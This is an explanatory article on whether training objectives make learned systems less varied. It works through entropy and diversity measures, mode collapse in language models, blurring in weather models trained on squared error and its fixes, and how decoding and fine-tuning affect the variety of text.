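# Whether training objectives bias learned systems toward predictable, low-variance behaviour

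## How a training objective can affect the variety of a system's outputs

Machine learning is a way of building software in which developers adjust a program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program does well on examples. Its performance is scored with either a loss, which should be low, or a reward, which should be high. A weather model's loss might be the squared difference between the forecast and actual temperatures, while a reward might be one point for each arithmetic problem solved. The training objective is to minimise the average loss or maximise the average reward. A procedure called an optimiser works towards this objective by changing the parameters in many small steps.

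Trained systems' outputs are often less varied than their training data or the outputs of earlier versions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The objective can be the cause, since predictable output provably scores better under some objectives. In other cases, the training data had little variety to begin with, or the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

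### Policies, sampling and the stages of training

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A rule that turns a situation into probabilities for the next action is called a policy. The term covers both a language model choosing words and a game-playing program choosing moves.

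Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. Here, spread means how much a system's outputs differ when it receives the same input repeatedly, and narrowing means a fall in spread that training produces, for whatever reason. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly all the probability goes to one or a few of many acceptable outputs.

Users can also change the spread of outputs without any training, by adjusting a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three options have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 66%. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to use the same sampling settings for both.

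Language models that have gone through post-training are widely reported to give less varied outputs than their base models, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) start from this observation in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check (a correct final answer, a passed software test) supplies the reward. Because each stage has its own objective and data, it is hard to tell which one causes the loss of variety.

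### What "low variance" can mean

A system can be predictable because it gives similar answers each time it receives the same prompt, or because it gives similar answers to different prompts, repeating the same structure and tone. These two properties don't always occur together. *ORPO* (2024), a paper on a preference-tuning method of that name, compared the method with the more established direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 160 prompts and two small language models. Both models varied less in their answers to the same prompt under ORPO than under DPO. But one of them, Phi-2, gave less similar answers to different prompts under ORPO. A model that fits its answers closely to each question could behave in this way.

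Different models can also give similar answers to one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, then looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. If the models had shared nothing, all 50 would have come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight. The spread of each model's own answers does not determine how similar the models are to each other. If ten models each repeat a different answer, none has any spread, but a person who consults all ten gets ten answers. If the ten instead share one broad distribution, each has high spread, but switching between them adds no variety.

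Finally, "low variance" can describe outcomes rather than outputs. A gambler who always bets on red behaves the same way every time, but the results vary. A model that solves an equation on every attempt, using a different method each time, gets steady rewards with varied outputs. An objective that favours steady outcomes does not necessarily favour repetitive behaviour, although the two are easy to confuse.

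Whether low variety is a fault depends on the task. The people interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026), who write and test prompts for language models, wanted consistent factual outputs and varied creative writing.

### Entropy, and one example under three objectives

Entropy is a number for how undecided a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

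Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers, A, B and C, and people choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the three terms −p ln p are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the entropy H is about 1.03. H would be at its maximum, 1.10, if people chose the three answers equally often, and zero if they always chose the same one. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Here it is 2.8, which means the choice is as varied as an even choice among 2.8 answers. Ecologists calculate the "effective number" of species in a habitat in the same way.

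An objective of matching the data, as in the training of a base model, does not favour less varied outputs. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the data. If the data contain A half the time, B three times in ten and C one time in five, the best possible model produces them at the same rates, and its entropy equals that of the data, 1.03 nats.

Suppose the system is trained on a reward instead of the data, and a checker gives one point to each of the three answers and nothing to any other. A policy that never outputs anything else earns an average of one point whether it keeps the original proportions or always outputs A, so the objective doesn't favour either. If A earns 1.01 points instead, the original proportions earn 1.005 on average, while always outputting A earns 1.01, more than any other policy. However small A's advantage, the best policy puts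 all its probability on A. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. This changes the result in ways that depend on the size of the penalty.

Squared error, which applies to numerical outputs, favours the average instead. Let A, B and C stand for 0, 10 and 20 millimetres of rain, and let the model give one number. The best forecast is the average, 7 millimetres, which has an expected squared error of 61, compared with 70 for a forecast of 10 and 110 for a forecast of no rain. The model gives 7 whenever it sees the same conditions, so its spread is zero, even though 7 millimetres is not one of the three possible outcomes. Squared error can therefore blend acceptable answers into a value that nobody would accept, whereas maximising reward selects one of those answers.

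### How researchers measure spread

Measuring accuracy alone will not show whether a system's outputs have become less varied. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from another researcher, Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Diversity therefore has to be measured separately, and the common measures of it sometimes give conflicting results.

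Token entropy is the measure of variety that takes the least extra computation, because a language model computes its next-token probabilities anyway. It is the entropy of those probabilities at each position, averaged over the answer. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, warn against treating it as the entropy of whole answers. If a 100-token proof depends on one even choice between two methods and every other token is fixed, the average token entropy is 0.693 (the entropy of an even choice) divided by 100, or about 0.007, although the model can produce two quite different proofs. If the model instead chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of the 100 positions, the average is 0.693, although every version expresses the same idea. Token entropy also pools successful attempts with failed ones, which Yu and colleagues found were generally more uncertain.

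Researchers use sentence embeddings to approximate how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Karouzos and colleagues use mean pairwise distance as their main measure, which is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. This distance can fall even as the wording becomes more varied, because different wordings can have the same meaning.

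Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity was about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8, which suggests that a shared topic and format can be enough to make two answers score as similar. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without comparable answers from people, however, it is unclear how much of the remaining effect is specific to models.

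Mean pairwise distance can also be unreliable for ranking collections by diversity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 measures ranked collections of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how far apart the categories were. The correlation between mean pairwise distance and the correct ranking was roughly half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and changing the embedding model changed the measure's strengths. They advise against using it. Researchers usually draw only a handful of answers per prompt, so the advice may not fully apply to such small samples, but small differences in this measure deserve little weight.

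One alternative that did better in those tests is the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it in terms of a table K that holds the similarity between every pair of n outputs, with 1 for identical outputs. Divide the table by n, find its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the similarities group together), and call them λ₁ to λₙ. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they have an entropy, and the score is its exponential:

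VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result, the Vendi score, is an effective number of distinct outputs. It ranges from 1 when all outputs are identical to n when n outputs are completely dissimilar. In the earlier example, 100 samples contain 50 of A, 30 of B and 20 of C. If the three answers are treated as completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is again 2.8. Average dissimilarity is harder to interpret because it levels off towards 1 as the number of equally common answers grows. It is 0.5 with two answers, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, while the Vendi score doubles at each step.

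Faults in the similarity function carry over into the Vendi score. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a paper on "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI model), applied a variant of the score to 73 websites and found them equivalent to 12 distinct designs. Cropping the page images raised the figure to as much as 16.3, while sorting the sites into visual types and counting those lowered it to 8 or 6, depending on the formula. An effective number can also hide the shape of a distribution. Of the 617 time metaphors in which a model committed to one comparison, 85.1% used the river and the rest were scattered among minor alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of 1.86 from the labelled comparisons, which could be mistaken for two competing ideas. Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi score also does not measure quality, so a varied set of nonsense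 can score highly.

Where an automatic check exists, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over all problems. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Codex, the programming model in their paper, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample, and repeated sampling raised the figure to 70.2% with 100. Spread matters here. For one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 when only one sample counted and 0.8 when there were a hundred.

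Two models that solve the same share of problems in one attempt (pass@1) can differ greatly when given more attempts (pass@k). Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts the first still solves half the problems and the second solves nearly all of them.

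Still, pass@k measures coverage and only indirectly reflects spread. A model that gives the same correct answer every time scores 100%, because pass@k does not measure how many different correct solutions a model can find. Using it also assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer from the k. The estimate depends on independent draws and on an n that is reasonably large compared with k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) found that evaluators violate these conditions when they substitute the number of tests on a single program for the number of attempts.

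### Four possible causes of narrowing

The best solution to a training objective may be one whose outputs vary little. Squared error is the clearest example, and a reward with a single highest-scoring answer has the same effect. More data and longer training do not help, because both bring the system closer to that solution. Fixing the problem requires a different objective. However, a developer may stop training well before the system reaches the best solution, so an objective with a single best answer does not always produce a system that gives only that answer.

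A system's outputs may lack variety because its training data does. An objective of matching the data preserves the proportions in that data. If 95 out of 100 example answers are A, a well-trained model will say A 95% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this explanation for the low variety after supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two other models. Changing the data while keeping the objective the same would test it.

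The path of the optimiser can matter even when the objective is indifferent. Go back to the checker that gives A, B and C one point each. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, every update raises the probability of the answer just sampled, in proportion to its reward. With equal rewards these pushes cancel out on average, but not in any particular run. A few early draws of A make A more likely to come up again, and the policy can drift towards it by luck. Yu and colleagues use an approximation for the change in entropy over one small update:

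ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Here π is the current probability of each token, Δz is the change in its raw score, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. An update that mostly raises the scores of already likely tokens therefore lowers the entropy. The formula gives the direction of this change but does not measure whether it was useful.

Removing wrong answers also lowers spread, and this reduction is intended. Yu and colleagues show that the entropy of whole answers is exactly the sum of uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, variety among correct answers and variety among wrong ones, with the last two weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose a model is right half the time, choosing among A, B and C in the usual proportions, and otherwise gives one of five equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.51 + 0.80, or about 2.01,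 which is equivalent to 7.5 effective answers. If training removes every error but leaves the proportions of A, B and C unchanged, the entropy falls to 1.03, or 2.8 effective answers, even though no correct answer has been lost.

Researchers can separate this cause from the others by measuring the spread among correct answers only, before and after training. This requires a reliable way to identify correct answers. Mathematics and programming have one, although a checker that looks only at the final answer will also accept correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. No such check exists for a metaphor about time, and how much of the lost variety was worth keeping is partly a matter of taste.

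## Weather models trained on squared error

Developers trained the first generation of machine-learned weather models to minimise squared error. These models are often more accurate than physics-based ones, but their forecasts lose fine detail and understate extremes, especially several days ahead. These flaws arise largely because squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes, whatever the quantity being forecast. In the earlier rain example, that average was 7 millimetres.

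### Why the best prediction is an average

Let Y be the quantity to predict and x the information available at the time. The conditional mean, m, is the average of Y over all cases that share this information. For any prediction a, write the error Y − a as (Y − m) + (m − a) and square it:

E[(Y − a)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + 2(m − a) E[Y − m | x] + (m − a)²

The middle term is zero because Y equals m on average. The first term does not depend on a. The remaining term, (m − a)², is zero only when a = m, so every other prediction has a larger expected squared error.

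These best predictions also vary less from day to day than the weather does. This follows from the law of total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here X is the information on a randomly chosen day and m(X) is the best forecast for that day. The last term is the uncertainty that remains given that information. Suppose the expected rainfall is 7 millimetres on half of all days and 17 on the rest, with a remaining variance of 61 in both cases. The forecasts then have a variance of 25, while the rain has a variance of 86. More uncertainty remains about later days, so the best forecasts for them are closer to the seasonal average.

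In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) derive the same shrinkage from the correlation ρ between forecast and outcome. If the weather has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is lowest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an expected error of 1.2, while forecasting the average every day gives 1.0 and reducing the forecast's standard deviation to 0.4 gives 0.84. Meteorologists call the underlying problem the double penalty, because a forecast with a storm in the wrong place is penalised both where it shows the storm and where the storm really is. A weaker, smoother storm therefore scores better.

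### Steering, images and robots

An average of good actions can be a bad action. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and human drivers steer left (−1) in half of the demonstrations and right (+1) in the other half. If a model steers by an amount a, its expected squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

Steering fully left or fully right gives an error of 2, and going straight gives 1. The trained driver therefore goes straight and hits the obstacle, which none of the demonstrators did. A model trained to match the data would instead go left half the time and right half the time.

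Researchers found this problem in other fields before weather forecasting. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2016), in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*, found that squared error produced blurry video frames. If an object could move either way, the average frame shows a smear of both. They added an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell real frames from predicted ones and the predictor is rewarded for frames that the second network classifies as real. Ledig and colleagues used a similar loss in 2017 for SRGAN, a system that enlarges photographs. Networks trained on squared error had smaller pixel errors but over-smooth textures, and human raters preferred SRGAN's images. In robotics, Chi and colleagues (2023) tested Diffusion Policy on tasks that included pushing a block that the robot could approach from either side. The method samples from the range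 of demonstrated actions, so the robot takes one side instead of averaging the two.

### How squared error blurs a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) introduced GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days. They trained it on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The loss was the squared error averaged over consecutive forecast steps, and they increased the number of steps during training from one to twelve (three days). GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

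Lam and colleagues also found that GraphCast's forecasts were too smooth at short and medium wavelengths, increasingly so at longer lead times. HRES solves physical equations and does not blur like this, so part of GraphCast's advantage could have come from blurring alone. To check, they fitted the blurring filter that minimised squared error for each model. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets, so most of its lead reflected better forecasting. Versions trained on fewer steps were less blurry but also less accurate at long lead times, even after optimal blurring.

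Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry measured how much detail was missing. GraphCast's grid points are only about 28 kilometres apart, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy in variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres, and a larger share at finer scales. Its five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 kilometres of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, GraphCast underestimated intensity more at longer lead times.

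Forecasts of extremes suffer most, because an average of several possible outcomes rarely reaches a record. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted forecasts of record-breaking weather over land in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month. The three learned models each gave a single forecast. Such models typically minimise either squared error, which favours the mean, or absolute error, which favours the median.

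| Model | Heat records forecast for each one observed | Heat records missed | Wind records forecast for each one observed | Wind records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1.52 | 47% | 0.99 | 62% |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 70% | 0.27 | 91% |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 73% | 0.15 | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 82% | 0.18 | 96% |

HRES missed fewer records but raised more false alarms. About 65% of its heat-record forecasts were wrong, compared with 29% of Aurora's.

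### When the average is the right forecast

Whether this smoothing is a fault depends on what the forecast is for. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that it results from the chosen target, not from a deficiency in the model. If a user wants one number and will score it by squared error, the conditional mean is the best forecast, and a forecast with realistic extremes would score worse. Means also add up, so a reservoir manager who sums the expected rainfall for thirty days gets the expected total for the month.

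The mean is less useful when the consequences are not proportional to the quantity being forecast. Wind power, for example, grows with the cube of wind speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15 metres per second, the cube of the average speed is 1,000, but the average of the cubes is 1,750, so the mean speed understates the expected power. A flood forecaster needs the probability of heavy rain, which the mean alone cannot give. A map of averages is also not a possible state of the atmosphere, so it is a poor guide to how a particular storm might look.

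Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the missed records. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that learned models fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, and took this as a sign of the models' limited ability to extrapolate beyond past weather. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast of the mean would show this pattern. In the rain example, 7 millimetres is the best forecast, but it is 13 millimetres too low whenever 20 millimetres fall. Such a forecast underpredicts if only the wettest days are examined, and the shortfall grows as the definition of "wettest" gets stricter.

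Scoring only the days when a record occurred also rewards models that forecast records too often, because false alarms aren't counted. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored the models this way. It came last at longer lead times under a score that included false alarms, but that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equivalent miss, which favours cautious models. It may be fairer to correct each model's habitual over- or understatement before comparing them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by Biegert and other co-authors, converted each single forecast into a probability distribution fitted to the observed outcomes. GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, were then the most informative about extremes in most settings. Because the fit used the same data as the evaluation,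 forecasters may not achieve all of this gain in practice. Still, the result suggests that the models often detected the conditions for an extreme but understated its size.

### Changing the loss

If squared error causes the blurring, changing the loss should remove it while the model and data stay the same. Subich and colleagues did this with GraphCast. They split the squared error by spatial scale. At each scale, let a be the strength of variation in the forecast, b its strength in the real weather, and c how well the two patterns line up (1 if perfectly). The squared error is

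(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

A model that cannot predict where the features will be has a low c, and it can reduce the second term by shrinking a, the strength of the features it forecasts. Subich and colleagues replaced ab in that term with the larger of a² and b². Shrinking a below the real strength, b, then no longer reduces the penalty for misplaced features, so the best forecast strength is a = b.

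About 26 GPU-days of further training with this loss restored the fine detail. Forecasts of cyclone intensity no longer had the extra weakness, and errors in cyclone position stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the objective caused the blurring, since the architecture and the source of the data did not change. The paper reports that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, but the two figures use different criteria. The original model had too little variation below 1,250 kilometres, while the new one had slightly too much below 160.

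The modified model still gives one forecast for each starting state, so its spread is zero. An ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period, can show how uncertain the weather is. Forecasting centres that use physics-based models make ensembles by slightly varying the starting conditions and the model. Doing the same with learned models trained on squared error tends to produce forecasts that are too similar to one another.

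Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, built an ensemble with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from examples. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) explains that GenCast starts each 12-hour step from noise, gradually refines it into a possible weather state, and uses the result as input for the next step. Different noise leads to different forecasts. GenCast was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

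Diffusion models avoid blurring even though they usually learn to remove noise by minimising squared error. In the steering example, suppose z is a demonstrated action of −1 or +1 plus random noise with standard deviation s. The best guess of the original action under squared error is tanh(z/s²), which ranges from −1 to 1. If z is 0.3 and the noise is large (s = 2), the guess is 0.07, close to the useless average of 0. With little noise (s = 0.5), the same z gives 0.83, because it now most likely came from a driver who steered right. As the noise is reduced step by step, a small random lean towards one side grows until the output settles on that side. The model still predicts averages, but in the later steps it averages over outcomes that are nearly the same.

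### A score that rewards the right amount of spread

Another solution is to score the whole distribution of forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for an outcome y, using two independent draws X and X′ from the forecast:

CRPS = E|X − y| − 0.5 E|X − X′|

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, and the subtracted term lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. If a model's forecasts are all the same, the subtracted term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

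In the steering example, a driver who always goes straight has an expected score of 1, as does one who always goes left. A driver who chooses −1 or +1 at random is also at an average distance of 1 from the demonstrator, but two of this driver's choices differ by 1 on average, and half of that difference is subtracted, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Choosing between −3 and +3 exaggerates the spread and raises the score to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. In general, the expected score is lowest when the forecast distribution equals the true one.

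Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, used this score to train a version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The model receives random noise as an extra input, and training compares two or four forecasts from the same starting point with what happened. With so few forecasts, the standard formula gives too little credit for spread, and only half as much as it should with two, because it includes the zero distance between each forecast and itself. The "fair" version leaves those zeros out of the average, but if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the other can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues therefore used a blend, 95% fair and 5% standard.

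The AIFS trained on squared error lost small-scale detail between day 1 and day 10, while the version trained on CRPS (AIFS-CRPS) kept a realistic amount throughout. The two models have largely the same architecture, which again suggests that the loss caused the difference. AIFS-CRPS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most variables above the surface, but for some variables its spread was too large relative to its errors. Lang and colleagues attribute this to starting conditions designed for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors.

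### Ensemble forecasts in use

ECMWF began running the CRPS-trained model operationally, as AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts at a time, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% for measures such as surface temperature. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that it predicted near-ground wind at weather stations less skilfully than the physics-based ensemble. When up to 446 millimetres of rain fell in 24 hours in the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS more so. Its coarser grid, at about 30 kilometres compared with 9, probably explains part of the difference, because a better loss cannot restore detail that is too small for the grid.

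Learned ensembles have done well at forecasting record heat. Wessel and colleagues compared a version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of observed heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Forecasts can therefore have too little spread even without a training objective. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the learned ensembles' probabilities for extremes still scored better.

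Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles and found more mixed results for wind. Two days ahead, three of them scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble on wind records, while a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. At ten days, two of the three scored slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble on winds far beyond the old record. All four did better on heat records, but about 99% of WeatherNext 2's two-day gain came from cases where no record occurred, so the gain mostly reflected fewer false alarms. The results also depended on which reconstruction of the weather was used as the truth. When judged against ECMWF's operational data instead of ERA5, three of the four had overall temperature scores 43–61% worse than the physics-based ensemble at two days.

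## Language models trained to predict text

Squared error favours a forecast close to the average, but the usual loss for language models does not have this effect. Their text can still be repetitive or narrow. The causes include how words are chosen from the model's probabilities, narrow training examples, and sampling errors that build up when models are trained on one another's text.

### Cross-entropy and the spread of the data

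A base model gives every possible next token a probability q. Its loss at each position is −log q for the token that actually came next, so a token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. If the true probabilities are p, the average loss, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. Because log x is never greater than x − 1,

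−KL = Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. At the lowest possible loss, the model has the same spread as the data.

For the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lowest possible loss is 1.03. A model that is too varied, giving each answer a third of the probability, has a loss of 1.10. A model that is too narrow, giving 90% to A and 5% to each of the others, has a loss of 1.55. A model that gives A all the probability has an infinite loss, because B and C also occur. Cross-entropy can penalise missing variety much more than excess variety. The same holds for whole texts, since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

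A real model only gets near the minimum, because its data, size and training time are limited. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, derive a limit on how wrong its spread can then be. They measure spread by the collision probability C = Σ pᵢ², the chance that two independent draws are the same. It is 0.38 for the three answers. They prove that

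|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

If the loss on a one-token answer is 0.01 above its minimum, the collision probability is off by at most 0.1. The limit is much weaker for long texts, because the excess loss adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 300-token text has an excess loss of 3. The limit is then 1.7, which has no effect because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Choosing the most likely words

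After training, a separate procedure called decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Sampling picks each token at random according to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely ones, to find a text with a high overall probability. Greedy decoding and beam search both discard variety the model has learned.

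The most likely sequence can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although nearly every real sequence has around 40 tails.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared decoding methods on one model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. The model continued 5,000 passages of web text, up to a length of 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

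| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The last four rows all come from the same trained model, so the training objective can't explain the differences between them. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more likely. Greedy decoding can't escape such a loop, but sampling will eventually draw a different word.

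Ordinary sampling had the opposite fault of often producing incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together receive too much probability. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to unsuitable tokens, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Their solution, nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%. This deliberately reduces the variety of the text, and much of the variety it removes is error.

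Chatbot researchers had encountered the problem of overly likely text a few years earlier. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles, in which 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". Under beam search, that phrase was the model's top reply when they asked its name, its age or what it was doing.

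*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that generic replies tend to be alike, while specific ones divide their probability among many versions. Suppose 2% of people answer "What is your name?" with "I don't know", and 60% give one of 100 equally common names, so that each name has a probability of 0.6%. Sampling from these replies produces a name 30 times as often as "I don't know", but a search for the most likely reply always returns "I don't know".

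Li and colleagues blamed the objective of maximising likelihood, yet they trained their models with it and changed only the decoding. One version chose the reply T to a message S that had the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The second term lowers the score of replies that are common whatever the message. Another version reranked the candidate replies by how well a second model could predict the message from the reply. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. The first model's candidates therefore already included the more varied replies.

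### What example answers can teach

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy too, so a model trained on example answers that vary little should produce answers that vary little. This may have happened to the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Preference tuning has a different objective and can narrow outputs in other ways.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a base model already favours certain answers and that fine-tuning mainly brings them out. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. None of the 30 metaphors dealt with these topics or used the images the model later favoured. The model still favoured one image for each of four topics (time, nostalgia, doubt and language), but its metaphors for the fifth, hope, were more varied.

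Further runs added one example metaphor for each of the five topics. When the example used the model's most common image for a topic, that image's share of the answers rose to 48–92%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share was only 1–12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich did not lead the model to use that comparison, and 48% of its time metaphors still used the river.

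Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This seems too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich when they repeated the example five to seven times in a training set of about 1,000. The source of the original preferences is also unclear. A base model that reproduced its data perfectly would favour the river if people do, but an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict whether the model favoured it.

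### Models that are more varied than their target

To compare each model's spread with that of the people it was meant to imitate, Skobelev, Fithian and Han divided the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices. A ratio below 1, which they call over-dispersion, means the model is more varied than its target.

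The experiment started with four chat models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma series and two from Alibaba's Qwen. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question from the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies or the World Values Survey. The target was how often two real members of the group gave the same answer. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, while Qwen3.5-2B was already close to 1. All four models had already been instruction-tuned, so their initial narrowness is weak evidence about the effect of predicting ordinary text.

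Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Small amounts of data sometimes made the match worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling.

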